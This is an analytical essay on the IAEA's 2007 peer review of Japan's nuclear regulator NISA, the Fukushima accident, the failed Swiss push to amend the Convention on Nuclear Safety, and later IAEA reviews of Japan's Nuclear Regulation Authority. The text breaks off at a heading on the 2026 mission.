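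In 2001 the government reorganised its ministries, created NISA and moved about 90 of the Science and Technology Agency's staff into it. But it attached NISA to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE), which planned the national energy supply and promoted nuclear power. ANRE belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the renamed trade ministry. METI's minister signed the reactor licences and was also responsible for energy policy. By law, the minister had to put safety first if the two responsibilities conflicted.

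Two other bodies shared the work. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), five commissioners with their own staff in the Cabinet Office, wrote safety guides and checked NISA's reviews of licence applications. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) carried out inspections for NISA. Parliament set up JNES after the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, admitted to falsifying safety records at its plants.

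### Six days in June

The review team had ten experts from nine countries: Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, Mexico, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led it, and two IAEA staff members coordinated the work. Japan set the scope. It asked the team to review nuclear power plant safety, but not radiation protection, and to comment on how NISA informed the public.

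NISA first assessed itself using the IAEA questionnaire. In February 2007 an advance party of five spent four days in Tokyo going through the answers and choosing topics for "policy dialogues" in the main mission. The final list had 13 topics, including NISA's staff, its inspections, ageing plants, communication and the IRRS method itself. Neither severe accidents nor natural hazards had its own topic, although the February agenda had included presentations on accident management and on a revised guide to earthquake-resistant design.

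The main mission ran from Monday 25 to Saturday 30 June. The reviewers spent three days in presentations and discussions at NISA. On Thursday four of them visited TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and the local inspectors' office, while the others held interviews in Tokyo. The programme required a draft report by midday on Friday, leaving NISA the afternoon to consider it and Saturday to discuss its comments with the reviewers.

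The planners wanted the reviewers to have "sufficient contact with reality", and in February they proposed meetings with local governments and non-governmental organisations. The list of visits in the final report includes neither. The team met NSC, JNES, ANRE, a member of a government advisory committee, the federation of electricity companies and the industry's own safety institute. Everyone it interviewed worked in or advised the system under review, so the interviews included no outside critics of NISA.

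### What the team concluded

The summary of findings lists 10 recommendations, 18 suggestions and 17 good practices. The reviewers warned readers not to use these numbers to measure the regulator's quality or to compare countries. This is sensible because the findings range from the legal powers of inspectors to a chart of NISA's office procedures. The reviewers' priorities are more informative than the counts. The executive summary lists five matters for urgent attention: the division of roles between NISA and NSC, human and organisational factors, staff planning, relations with industry, and NISA's management system. It leaves out NISA's independence, the limits on its inspectors and the lack of rules on severe accidents.

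The team found that NISA was "effectively independent from ANRE", as the IAEA standard requires, and suggested only that the law could show this more clearly in future. It noted that METI also promoted nuclear energy, but did not separately judge whether NISA was independent from METI.

The report gives little support for this judgement beyond the law's instruction to the minister and a METI strategic plan based on it. Several facts elsewhere in the report count against it. One of NISA's two categories of staff, called "policy makers", consisted of career METI officials who moved between the ministry's departments every few years. An official who had to decide on a costly safety measure might therefore expect to work next for the part of the ministry that wanted the plant running. The government was also cutting administrative posts by 5%, and another ministry made the final decision on how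 many people NISA could employ.

The reviewers also recorded that NISA, NSC and the Atomic Energy Commission, which advised on energy policy, had never taken conflicting positions on a licence. They presented this as a description of how the system worked. The three bodies may have worked carefully and agreed on the merits, but a second check that had never produced a disagreement should have prompted questions.

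**Severe accidents.** A beyond-design-basis accident is one worse than those the plant was designed to withstand. The team stated that Japan had no legal regulations on such accidents, because "Japanese plants are considered to be adequately safe as ensured by preventive measures". The authorities had strongly urged operators to prepare for severe accidents, but the preparations remained voluntary. In suggestion S8, the team asked NISA to "continue to develop the systematic approach" to considering these accidents, but it did not ask for binding rules.

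The reviewers said that NISA's "relationship management" programme with industry "reflects best practice". It included regular meetings between NISA's director general and the presidents of the power companies, plant visits by senior officials, and a pocket handbook of ten rules to help inspectors build trust with plant staff. In two suggestions, the reviewers encouraged NISA to build more openness, mutual understanding and trust. If anything, they worried that NISA was too domineering, because it seemed to them to overrule operators instead of listening to them.

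The team was much firmer about inspections. Japanese law allowed them only at set times, and at other times an inspector's freedom to question staff or ask for documents could depend on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended that NISA's inspectors be allowed to inspect at any time. It also recommended a clearer legal basis for shutting down a plant because of poor management, since the law was clear only about shutdowns for faulty equipment.

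The reviewers knew about the falsified records and wrote that there had been "planned cover-ups" of events. They accepted NISA's statement that it had seen no sign of cover-ups since improving its inspections. They observed that incidents at foreign plants had usually not led to changes in Japan unless a similar one happened there, and recommended that NISA use inspection and enforcement to make operators learn from foreign incidents.

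### The accident

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's Pacific coast. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running, and the chain reaction stopped in all three. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, but its emergency generators started and the safety systems worked as designed. A tsunami then flooded the site.

According to the IAEA director general's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the water disabled nearly all the emergency power supply, including most of the direct-current supply that ran the instruments and controls. Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the reactors still needed cooling. The operators could not read key measurements or relieve the pressure in the reactors quickly enough to pump in water. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted. In Unit 3 the melting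 began about 43 hours after the tsunami, and large releases of radioactive material started about four hours later. Hydrogen from the damaged reactors exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. The fuel in Units 5 and 6 did not melt because it had cooled since those reactors were shut down some time earlier, and because one generator at Unit 6 survived the flood.

At the peak, 160,000 people had to leave their homes, according to Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a review by a Japanese think tank. It reports no deaths from direct exposure to radiation. It also gives an official count of 2,301 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture related to the earthquake and the evacuation, up to March 2020.

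The plant's designers had prepared for a tsunami 3.1 metres high, the level that waves from an earthquake in Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. TEPCO later reassessed the danger several times, though no rule required it to. In 2009 it estimated 6.1 metres and raised the motors of some cooling pumps. But between 2007 and 2009 it had also made trial calculations using a model that a government earthquake research body proposed in 2002. One assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima and produced a wave that would flood the main buildings and run up to around 15 metres, about as high as the 2011 tsunami.

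TEPCO and NISA both thought the result needed more study. TEPCO and other companies asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the model, and the review was still going on when the tsunami came. In the meantime, TEPCO took no temporary precautions, such as protecting the emergency generators from water, and NISA did not require any. There had already been a warning at the plant in 1991, when water from a corroded pipe leaked into the room housing Unit 1's emergency power system.

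### What the investigations found

In 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, the National Diet, blamed bureaucrats' habit of putting their own organisation's interests ahead of public safety. It said the nuclear industry had avoided learning from Chernobyl and from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, and that it had become "accepted practice to resist regulatory pressure" and to cover up small accidents. The Associated Press's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016) lists collusion between regulators and the industry among the causes that the government, parliamentary and private investigations identified.

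Given these findings, the praise for NISA's relationship management looks like the team's worst misjudgement. The reviewers could see the programme's meetings, newsletters and handbook, but they had much less opportunity to see whether NISA could impose something the companies strongly opposed. A regulator could run a well-organised programme of contacts whether or not it could do that.

The IAEA's 2015 report, with contributions from about 180 experts from 42 countries, put less weight on motives. It traced the failures to a shared belief that Japanese plants were already safe, which TEPCO, NISA and the government did not challenge. This belief discouraged NISA from using its authority. In some cases Japan did not update regulations or hold complex emergency drills, out of concern that the public might think the plants were unsafe.

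On most of the weaknesses that the IAEA described in 2015, the 2007 team had already made some finding:

| Subject | What the team asked for in 2007 (IAEA) | Grade | What the agency concluded in 2015 (IAEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | A law that reflects NISA's independence from ANRE more clearly | Suggestion | NISA did not exercise enough authority to challenge beliefs about safety |
| Beyond-design-basis accidents | Continued work on a systematic approach | Suggestion | The lack of requirements contributed to TEPCO's poor preparation |
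| Periodic safety reviews | One summary report to NISA on each plant | Suggestion | Operators did not have to re-examine outside hazards such as tsunamis |
| Inspectors' access | Authority to inspect at any time | Recommendation | Rigid inspections limited NISA's ability to find safety problems |
| NISA and NSC | Clearer roles | Recommendation | It was not fully clear who could issue binding instructions without delay |
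| Lessons from other plants | Enforcement to make operators learn from them | Recommendation | Floods elsewhere led to no design changes at Fukushima Daiichi |
| Tsunamis | Nothing | None | The estimate of about 15 metres led to no interim protection |

In its 2015 account, the IAEA overstates two of the 2007 mission's criticisms. It says the mission suggested that the law reflect NISA's independence from METI more clearly, but the 2007 text mentions only independence from ANRE. It also says the mission suggested a need for regulatory requirements on beyond-design-basis accidents, whereas the 2007 team described the lack of such requirements without asking NISA to introduce them. These may be mistakes made in summarising a long document, but both make the mission look more perceptive, and the IAEA was describing its own service.

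### After the mission

Eighteen days after the reviewers visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, an earthquake shook the plant and stopped its running reactors. Underground fire-fighting pipes broke and flooded part of the Unit 1 reactor building. The IRRS report, which the IAEA issued in December 2007, does not mention the earthquake. The omission is defensible in a record of what the team saw in June, but the earthquake could have led the IAEA and NISA to re-examine natural hazards and flooding.

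The IAEA sent experts back to the plant for a second visit. According to World Nuclear News' *Follow-up IAEA mission publishes findings* (2008), they examined its resistance to earthquakes, its physical condition and fire safety, and found no significant damage to the parts that mattered for safety. They did not review NISA, so the visit was not an IRRS follow-up, though it is easily mistaken for one.

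Japan does not appear to have invited an IRRS follow-up to the 2007 mission. The next IRRS mission came in January 2016 and examined NISA's successor. When the IAEA sent a follow-up team in 2020, its announcement called the 2016 visit the initial mission. On the usual timetable, a follow-up to the 2007 mission would have been due between mid-2009 and mid-2011, so Japan was not yet late when the accident happened. But a visit in 2009 or 2010 would have shown that the law on inspections had not changed, and it might have revealed the new tsunami calculations.

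Japan also reported to the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 2007 and 2010. Its reports in this period described several serious events, including a burst pipe that killed five workers at the Mihama plant in 2004 and earthquakes that affected the Onagawa and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plants. They also described NISA's regular inspections of Japanese plants. The report for the 2011 review meeting covered the rules for operators' safety management and NISA's approval of them.

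The two kinds of review could also reinforce each other's errors. In April 2008, the Convention's meeting questioned the separation of some countries' regulators without naming the countries. Anyone who wondered whether Japan was among them could read in the IRRS report, published four months earlier, that NISA met the international standard.

### Missed, softened or ignored

One explanation for the mission's failure to prevent the accident is that the reviewers missed the problem, and this explanation fits the tsunami risk best. The team listed eight IAEA documents that it judged the regulator against. Seven dealt with how regulators work and manage themselves, and the eighth set out general safety principles. None covered the choice of a site or the hazards it faces. TEPCO probably had not yet calculated that a wave could reach 15 metres, and even if it had, ten visitors would have been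 unlikely to find the calculation in six days.

This is only a partial excuse. The team could have asked what an operator had to do when new research showed that a hazard was greater than expected, which is a question about regulation and does not depend on the height of a wave. No rule in Japan required a reassessment in that case. The revised earthquake guide, which NSC had issued in 2006 and which was on the February agenda, contained only brief, general statements about tsunamis. The reviewers could have discovered both facts from material within their scope.

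The reviewers accurately described Japan's lack of rules on severe accidents, but they responded only with a suggestion, S8, that NISA "continue" work that had been voluntary for 15 years. The report's format allowed a stronger finding, because all 18 suggestions cite the same kind of IAEA requirement as the recommendations do. S8 cites the rule that an applicant must provide a detailed demonstration of safety before receiving a licence. The team described a country that did not apply this rule to the worst accidents, so it had grounds for a recommendation.

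The soft wording may have more charitable explanations. In its plans for severe accidents, TEPCO assumed that power would soon return, that batteries and compressed air would remain available, and that only one reactor would be in trouble. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that these assumptions were typical of international practice at the time. Regulators whose own operators made the same assumptions would not have found TEPCO's plans alarming. The team may also have thought Japan was making progress and wanted to encourage it. NISA commented on the draft before the team left, but the report does not show what NISA asked for, so there is no evidence that it negotiated the criticism down.

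The finding on independence falls somewhere between these two explanations. The reviewers had most of the facts, including where NISA sat in the government, who signed the licences and how staff moved around the ministry, but they drew the wrong conclusion. The standard had no test for effective independence, which probably made this easier. Regulators also rarely admit that they fear their ministry, especially in a self-assessment that the ministry will read. Unlike the reviewers, the parliamentary commission was investigating after the disaster and knew what to ask about.

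A third possibility is that Japan ignored good advice. The evidence is clearest on inspections, where the 2007 team made a specific recommendation, the stronger of its two grades of advice. In 2016 another IRRS team found that Japan's rules still did not let inspectors move freely around nuclear sites. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the 2016 team, said that the 2007 mission had raised the same problem and Japan had never acted, the Associated Press reported. The IAEA reached a similar verdict on severe accidents, writing that the 2007 suggestions "did not stimulate further efforts in this area". Japan made severe accident measures compulsory only in 2013, under its new regulator.

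It is harder to accuse NISA of ignoring S8 than of ignoring the recommendation on inspections, because NISA had been told to continue and could reply that it was doing so. The wording also gave NISA officials who wanted binding rules little to use against the industry or the ministry. The finding on independence, which said that the arrangement already met the standard, gave them little to use either.

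No single explanation covers all the faults. The reviewers missed the tsunami risk, used mild language about severe accidents, misjudged NISA's independence, and gave firm advice on inspections that Japan did not follow. If they had recommended binding rules on severe accidents just as firmly, Japan could still have failed to act on the advice, as it did with inspections for at least nine years. This one case cannot settle whether firmer advice would have worked, because changing the inspection system required new legislation, while NISA and its minister might have been able to tighten the rules on severe accidents more quickly. But it is a reason to doubt that stronger wording alone would have prevented the accident.

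### "Neither an inspection nor an audit"

Defenders of the mission can reply that such criticism misunderstands what an IRRS review is. The report's introduction describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and as a way for regulators to learn from each other that "accepts different approaches" to regulation. Japan chose the scope, and the ten reviewers had no powers of investigation. NISA had the legal duty to regulate, and TEPCO had the duty to run the plant safely, so it would be unfair to blame the reviewers for failing to do a job they were not given.

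The reply is right that the team did not visit Fukushima Daiichi and had no mandate to assess its sea wall or generators. It is also right that responsibility lay with TEPCO, which had the 15-metre estimate, and NISA, which had the authority to act on it.

The report of the 2007 review lists "an objective evaluation" of Japan's regulatory practices against international safety standards among the mission's objectives. The team called the regulatory framework comprehensive, the approach to inspection "systematic and robust", and the regulator, NISA, effectively independent. A team that only wanted to exchange experience could have left these judgments out. A minister or member of the public who read them could reasonably have concluded that foreign experts had checked Japan's regulator and found it sound, with some room for improvement.

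If the reply is right that a mission is a learning exercise and nobody should expect it to detect a captured regulator, then other governments also cannot cite a completed mission as evidence that a regulator is independent. Neither the Convention's review meetings nor the safeguards inspections could have audited NISA instead.

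## The failed attempt to amend the Convention after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, several governments wanted an international check that no state could decline. Between 2011 and 2015 they proposed compulsory review missions, then a set of amendments to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and finally one new paragraph on plant design. None of these proposals became law. In February 2015 the parties to the Convention instead adopted a political statement, the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety.

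### Compulsory missions

At the IAEA's ministerial conference in Vienna in June 2011, Switzerland (2011) proposed making the agency's voluntary missions compulsory. The IAEA would set the timetable, send an IRRS mission to every regulator once every ten years, and review individual plants, starting with those that had run longest. It would publish the reports, agree with the national regulator on deadlines for carrying out the recommendations, and check progress in follow-up missions. If a state did not act, the director general would inform the other member states.

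Under this plan, national authorities would still have issued every licence, and the only penalty would have been publicity. But a government could no longer have avoided a follow-up mission by not inviting one, which would have closed a gap that the 2007 review of Japan had exposed. The plan would not have helped where reviewers misjudged what they saw.

The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, also wanted firmer checks. Early drafts of the agency's Action Plan on Nuclear Safety included a target of reviewing 10% of the world's roughly 440 reactors within three years, and the option for the agency to pick them at random. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reports that the agency dropped both ideas and then weakened the wording on peer reviews. In one draft, states would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews", but in the next the agency only "strongly encouraged"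 them to host reviews voluntarily.

Diplomats attributed the changes mainly to pressure from the United States, China, India and Pakistan. Dahl, a Reuters reporter in Vienna, listed Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark among the countries that found the final plan too weak. According to AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011), the American ambassador argued that countries should first finish their own safety assessments and use existing programmes, while Switzerland called the plan "a considerable step backwards". All 151 member states endorsed it on 22 September 2011, six months after the accident.

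### The extraordinary meeting of 2012

The parties to the Convention held an extraordinary meeting in Vienna from 27 to 31 August 2012 to discuss the accident and the treaty. Sixty-four of the 75 parties attended. Russia and Switzerland had proposed amendments.

Russia had sent its proposals in June 2011. Article 6 of the Convention requires a state to review its existing plants when the treaty takes effect, and Russia wanted regular reassessments after that. It also wanted plant designs to account for several hazards striking at once, and it wanted states planning their first plant to follow IAEA recommendations on preparing for it.

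The amendments Switzerland proposed in April 2012 went further. Foreign or other outside experts would periodically review every regulator and the design and operation of every plant against the IAEA's requirements. The amendments would also require parties to publish their national reports and the questions they received, and would remove the rule that keeps the debates confidential.

The meeting adopted neither set. According to the IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012), the parties revised the guidelines for reports and review meetings, which they could do by consensus without amending the treaty, and set up a working group to consider amendments. They also annexed 15 objectives, including hosting review missions, publishing the results and keeping the regulator independent. These cover much of what Switzerland had wanted, but each party is only "encouraged to" pursue them.

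The next attempt was based on a passage of the 2012 report. In it, the parties agreed that plants should be designed, built and run with the objectives of preventing accidents, limiting the effects of any that happened and avoiding contamination outside the site. They also agreed that regulators should apply the same objectives to existing plants when looking for improvements. Every party at the meeting had accepted this wording, and Switzerland now proposed changing "should" to "shall".

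### One paragraph in Article 18

In December 2013 Switzerland submitted a new proposal that left out missions and transparency. It would have added one paragraph to Article 18, on design and construction. The first sentence would have required states to ensure that designers and builders aimed to prevent accidents, limit their effects and avoid "releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". The second would have applied these objectives to existing plants, "in order to identify and implement appropriate safety improvements".

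The amendment would have changed little in practice for new plants. Article 18 already requires defence in depth to prevent accidents and limit their effects. The amendment would have added the aim of avoiding contamination that keeps people from their homes for years, and manufacturers were already designing for that. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) gives examples: the American AP1000 is designed to hold molten fuel inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 have a "core catcher" outside it.

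The difficulty was applying the amendment to existing plants. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, and their designers had not planned for a molten core in this way. Builders of a new plant can install a core catcher before the reactor vessel goes in, but the owner of an existing plant would have to shut down the reactor, losing its revenue, and work beneath a radioactive vessel in a building that may not have room. Opponents argued that some of these changes were impossible and others so expensive that owners would have to close their plants.

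The wording made this fear hard to dismiss. Article 6 of the Convention calls for "reasonably practicable" improvements to old plants, a familiar phrase that lets a regulator weigh cost against benefit. The Swiss text used "appropriate" without defining it. This could mean that the owner of an old plant had to compare it with the new objectives and make sensible improvements, or that the plant had to come close to the safety of a new one. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* presented the amendment in the stricter sense, as extending the standards for new plants to older ones.

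European governments had for years made owners upgrade their plants continually, which Hibbs explains owners could afford because they sold electricity in regulated, largely monopolistic markets. American plants faced more competition, and their regulator had ordered fewer big design changes and relied on cheaper measures that it considered effective. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reported some industry estimates that French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones. The amendment would therefore have committed some of its opponents to spending that many of its supporters already required.

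### The rules for an amendment

Article 32 of the Convention lets any party propose an amendment. If the parties cannot agree on it by consensus, they can vote to send it to a diplomatic conference, which must meet within a year and should itself try for consensus before it votes. States then have to ratify the result, usually through their parliaments. The thresholds rise along the way:

| Step | Votes or ratifications required | With 77 parties (2015) | With 98 parties (2026) |
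|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the text to a conference | Two-thirds of parties present and voting, with half of all parties present | Depends on attendance | Depends on attendance |
| Adopting it without consensus | Two-thirds of all parties | 52 | 66 |
| Bringing it into force | Three-quarters of all parties | 58 | 74 |

The Convention took effect after only 22 ratifications, 17 of them from states with a working reactor. Amending it has become harder with each new member, even those that take little part. With 98 parties, an amendment can take effect if up to 24 do not ratify it, and the same number filed their national reports late or not at all in 2026.

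Under Article 32, an amendment also binds only the states that ratify it. If all 61 parties without power plants ratified one, it would need only 13 of the 37 parties with plants to enter into force. It could therefore take effect without any of the states with the largest nuclear programmes, and it would not apply to their reactors.

The precedents were discouraging. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision issuing directives to the Commission for the negotiation of amendments* (2015) noted that the parties had not amended the Convention since it took effect in 1996. Hibbs pointed to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, whose parties adopted an amendment in 2005. Although the amendment needed ratification by only two-thirds of them, it did not take effect until 2016.

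### The case for and against

At the spring 2014 review meeting, the parties voted by the required two-thirds majority to call a conference. According to WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, every European party supported the Swiss proposal, as did many others, both with and without nuclear plants.

Switzerland argued that because accidents have effects across borders, every state has an interest in how its neighbours run their reactors. WENRA, whose chair also headed the Swiss regulator, ENSI, held that the world could not tolerate another accident that left whole areas uninhabitable. It saw the amendment as a way to narrow the gap between countries that kept improving old plants and those that did not. According to ENSI's *Switzerland is lobbying to introduce stricter safety provisions for nuclear power plants* (2014), no party openly disputed the amendment's content.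 If so, a government that accepted the aim but refused to be bound by it owed its peers a reason.

The United States opposed the amendment because it believed the change would damage the treaty without making reactors safer. A senior State Department official told Dahl, in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*, that the Swiss were trying "to drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen", meaning that a strict obligation did not fit a treaty built on incentives. The official expected the amendment to cause years of controversy and draw attention away from real problems. Another American official told Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, that ratification would have distracted the parties from getting every member to participate fully. Some diplomats also feared that a tougher treaty would put off countries that already disliked peer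 review.

Russia and Canada also opposed the amendment. Russia had proposed its own amendments three years earlier, so the dispute was not simply about whether to change the treaty. American and Russian officials both objected to imposing European Union standards on everyone, and some governments saw the matter as one of national sovereignty. Reactor manufacturers lobbied their governments to ensure that new requirements would not favour a competitor's way of containing molten fuel.

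Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, led the preparations for the conference. He warned against a "two tiered" regime, with some states under the new rule and others under the old one. The Swiss regulator came to accept a version of this argument. It concluded that without the United States, China and India, many reactors would have escaped the stricter requirements, while the states ready to ratify either had no plants or already had similar rules.

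The worry that an amendment would create two tiers of parties is weaker than it seems. A state that did not ratify would have kept all its existing duties, so no reactor would have been subject to weaker rules than before. Europe was also moving into its own tier, since the EU had adopted a stricter directive in July 2014. But the parties could have lost unity in the review meetings, which matters because the treaty depends on states caring about each other's opinion.

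The argument from cost fits poorly with the claim that American plants were already safe enough. Critics of the amendment said that the American industry had spent billions of dollars on safety since Fukushima. The amendment would have required little more if that spending had met the Swiss objectives, and would have closed plants only if they fell short. The opponents' best answer is that nobody knew how much "appropriate" required, and that courts or anti-nuclear campaigners in a country that ratified the text might have read it strictly. Defining the word might have met that concern, or at least shown how much of the opposition was about drafting.

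### The Vienna Declaration

Grossi chaired an informal working group that met eight times between July 2014 and February 2015. Its members thought the conference should decide by consensus, and the conference agreed. This gave every opponent a veto, although Article 32 would have allowed a vote. The group had a substitute text ready when delegates from 71 parties met on 9 February 2015. Grossi told them in his opening speech that consensus on the Swiss amendment was impossible, and they adopted the substitute the same day.

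Switzerland could have pressed for a vote, but it would have needed 52 of the 70 states present to vote in favour (Euratom has no vote of its own). In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, the regulator's director, Hans Wanner, said that forcing a vote would have been "counterproductive". He attributed the resistance mainly to domestic politics, which would have kept many countries from ratifying, and to fear of the cost of upgrades.

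The Vienna Declaration has three principles:

1. States should have new plants designed, sited and built to prevent accidents. If one happens, the plant should limit releases that cause long-term contamination, and avoid releases that come early or are large enough to require long-term protective measures.
2. Operators should assess existing plants regularly throughout their lives to find improvements that serve the same objective, and make those that are "reasonably practicable or achievable" in good time.
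3. National rules should take account of the IAEA's safety standards and, where appropriate, of good practices from the review meetings.

Wanner noted that parts of this were more specific than the Swiss amendment, notably on early and large releases and on regular assessments. For existing plants, however, the parties had returned to the cost test of Article 6. Article 14 of the Convention already required safety assessments throughout a plant's life, so the second principle mainly added a goal for those assessments.

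The Declaration is not legally binding. The parties adopted its principles "to guide them, as appropriate", and no parliament had to ratify it, so it could apply at once. The parties agreed to report on the principles from the 2017 review meeting onwards and to include in each national report an overview of the improvements planned for existing plants. They also asked the IAEA to consider including the Declaration's technical content in its safety standards. The French regulator, which had supported the amendment, regarded the outcome as a setback because it left the parties' legal obligations unchanged.

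### From 2017 to 2026

The first test came two years later, at the 2017 meeting. Most parties reflected the principles in their national requirements, and most of those with power plants had no problems addressing them, according to a presentation by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2017). The Commission's executive vice-president, Ramzi Jammal, had presided over the meeting.

This could mean that the Declaration worked quickly, but it more likely means that it asked most states to do little they were not already doing, since new regulations and large plant modifications usually take longer than two years. The Swiss regulator had pointed out in 2015 that the EU and Switzerland already had similar requirements. The word "most" also leaves out the states with difficulties, which were the ones the amendment had aimed at, and the presentation did not name them.

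Later meetings produced even less detail. The parties reaffirmed their commitment in 2023, and in 2026 they wrote that the national reports "confirmed continued alignment with these principles". The IAEA's summary of the 2026 meeting gives no number of plants upgraded and mentions no national rule that changed because of the Declaration. National reports describe improvements to plants, but each state judges for itself whether its improvements are enough, and the cost test gives it wide discretion.

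Owners improved many plants after Fukushima, but much of that work began before the Declaration existed. Grossi told the 2015 conference that nearly all the parties with operating plants had already completed safety reassessments or committed to them, and that these had led to additional safety measures. The EU's rules also predated the Declaration and, unlike it, were binding. The Declaration may have helped regulators in some countries keep up the pressure, but there is no good evidence that any plant or rule would be different without it.

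Switzerland had more success with its demand that parties publish their national reports. It had dropped the demand, and no amendment required publication, but every party published its report for the 2017 meeting. Jammal had made transparency a priority, and publishing a report is easy for a government, so persuasion was enough. Persuasion did not open the debates or the country review reports to the public, and no later meeting made missions compulsory for all parties.

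The amendment would have given regulators in ratifying states a treaty duty to cite against reluctant operators, and neighbouring states a stronger basis for complaint. But the Convention has no court or sanctions, and Japan's regulator had failed to meet duties that were already binding. The states that opposed the amendment could also have declined to ratify it, and it would then not have bound them. The Declaration secured the agreement of all the governments at the conference, including those of the United States, Russia, China and India, but it left out what Switzerland had most wanted, a binding duty to bring old reactors closer to the safety of new ones.

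## Japan's new regulator under review and the Hamaoka data fraud

After Fukushima, Japan's parliament did more to change nuclear regulation than the parties to the Convention did. In 2012 it abolished NISA, the agency that an IRRS team had reviewed in 2007, and replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The IAEA has since sent IRRS teams to the NRA in 2016, 2020 and 2026. The 2016 team's advice helped bring about a new inspection law. Throughout this period the utility Chubu Electric gave the NRA misleading earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, and the NRA learned of it only from a whistleblower.

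### A commission outside the economy ministry

The prime minister appoints the NRA's five commissioners with parliament's consent. The NRA is an "Article 3 commission", which means it decides in its own name and no minister signs its licences. It is attached to the Ministry of the Environment, which does not promote nuclear power. A "no-return rule" is meant to stop its staff from going back to ministries that promote it, as NISA's career officials did every few years. The NRA also took over the work of the Nuclear Safety Commission, which had checked NISA's reviews. It must report to parliament each year through the prime minister, and its latest annual report records 67 commission meetings.

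In 2013 the NRA issued much stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents and applied them to existing plants, so every reactor must pass a new review before it can restart. The operator first applies for permission to change the plant's basic design, which includes the hazards it must withstand. It then needs approval for its detailed construction plans and its operating rules, and NRA inspectors check the finished work. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. By September 2026, 15 had resumed operation and 17 were at some stage of review, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). In 2024 the NRA refused an application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under Unit 2 of the Tsuruga plant.

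The NRA is clearly more independent than NISA was, but it has also lost some of its powers. Japan's reactor law used to limit reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension. In 2023, parliament removed that limit from the law and gave decisions on operating life to the economy ministry, METI, while the NRA still checks old reactors for safety. In *劣化する原子力規制* ("Deteriorating Nuclear Regulation"), a presentation for the environmental group FoE Japan, Mitsuta (2026) counts this among several recent changes that suit the operators.

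### Ten years to change the law on inspections

The 2016 team had 19 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff, about twice as many people as in 2007. Philippe Jamet, a commissioner of the French regulator, led it. During its 12-day stay, the team met officials from METI and other ministries as well as two utilities, and visited sites including the Takahama and Fukushima Daiichi plants. Jamet said that the NRA had "demonstrated its independence and transparency" (IAEA, 2016). The IAEA's reviewers had reached a similar verdict on NISA in 2007, but the law supported the 2016 verdict much better.

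The team made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. It advised the NRA to attract experienced staff and asked both the NRA and the operators to encourage a questioning attitude. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) also called for Japan to amend its legislation so that the NRA could inspect more effectively. Inspectors still could not move freely around nuclear sites, a weakness that the 2007 team had identified and Japan had not fixed.

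This time Japan acted, and parliament amended the reactor law in 2017. The government asked for a follow-up mission that August, and the team arrived in January 2020. It found that inspectors had gained the right to carry out unannounced inspections at any time, and it closed 10 of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020). That is about 85% of the total, almost exactly the average for follow-up missions in those years.

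This finding is the best evidence in Japan's record that a mission can change how a state controls its operators. The reviewers identified a specific problem and named the remedy, and a later team confirmed that parliament had adopted it. But much the same advice had changed nothing after 2007, so something else must have made the difference.

The Fukushima accident and the subsequent investigations had discredited weak regulation. The NRA also wanted to be a stronger regulator than NISA, and the 2016 team noted that the NRA's self-assessment had identified several of the weaknesses. A regulator cannot pass laws, but it can show a foreign recommendation to ministers and parliament. The mission probably helped the NRA obtain powers it already wanted. NISA, as part of METI, was probably in a weaker position to press for them.

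The 2020 team could confirm the new powers but not their effect, because the new inspection programme did not begin in full until April, about three months after the visit. Ramzi Jammal, the Canadian regulator who led the team, listed putting the programme into practice among the remaining challenges. Eight members of his team had also served in 2016. Their knowledge of the system must have saved time in an eight-day visit, but they were also partly judging the results of their own advice.

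Jammal also encouraged the NRA to talk more with the industry, saying that frequent communication "does not compromise regulatory independence". His team's report added that regulators in most countries benefit from taking part in training that operators run. The 2007 team had praised NISA for its close contacts with operators, so two missions 13 years apart both encouraged close contact between Japanese regulators and the industry. Regulators need to understand the plants they oversee, but Mitsuta complains that the NRA meets operators and their association repeatedly and never meets critical experts or citizens' groups. The missions gave much less attention to regulators' contact with critics and citizens.

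### The 2026 mission

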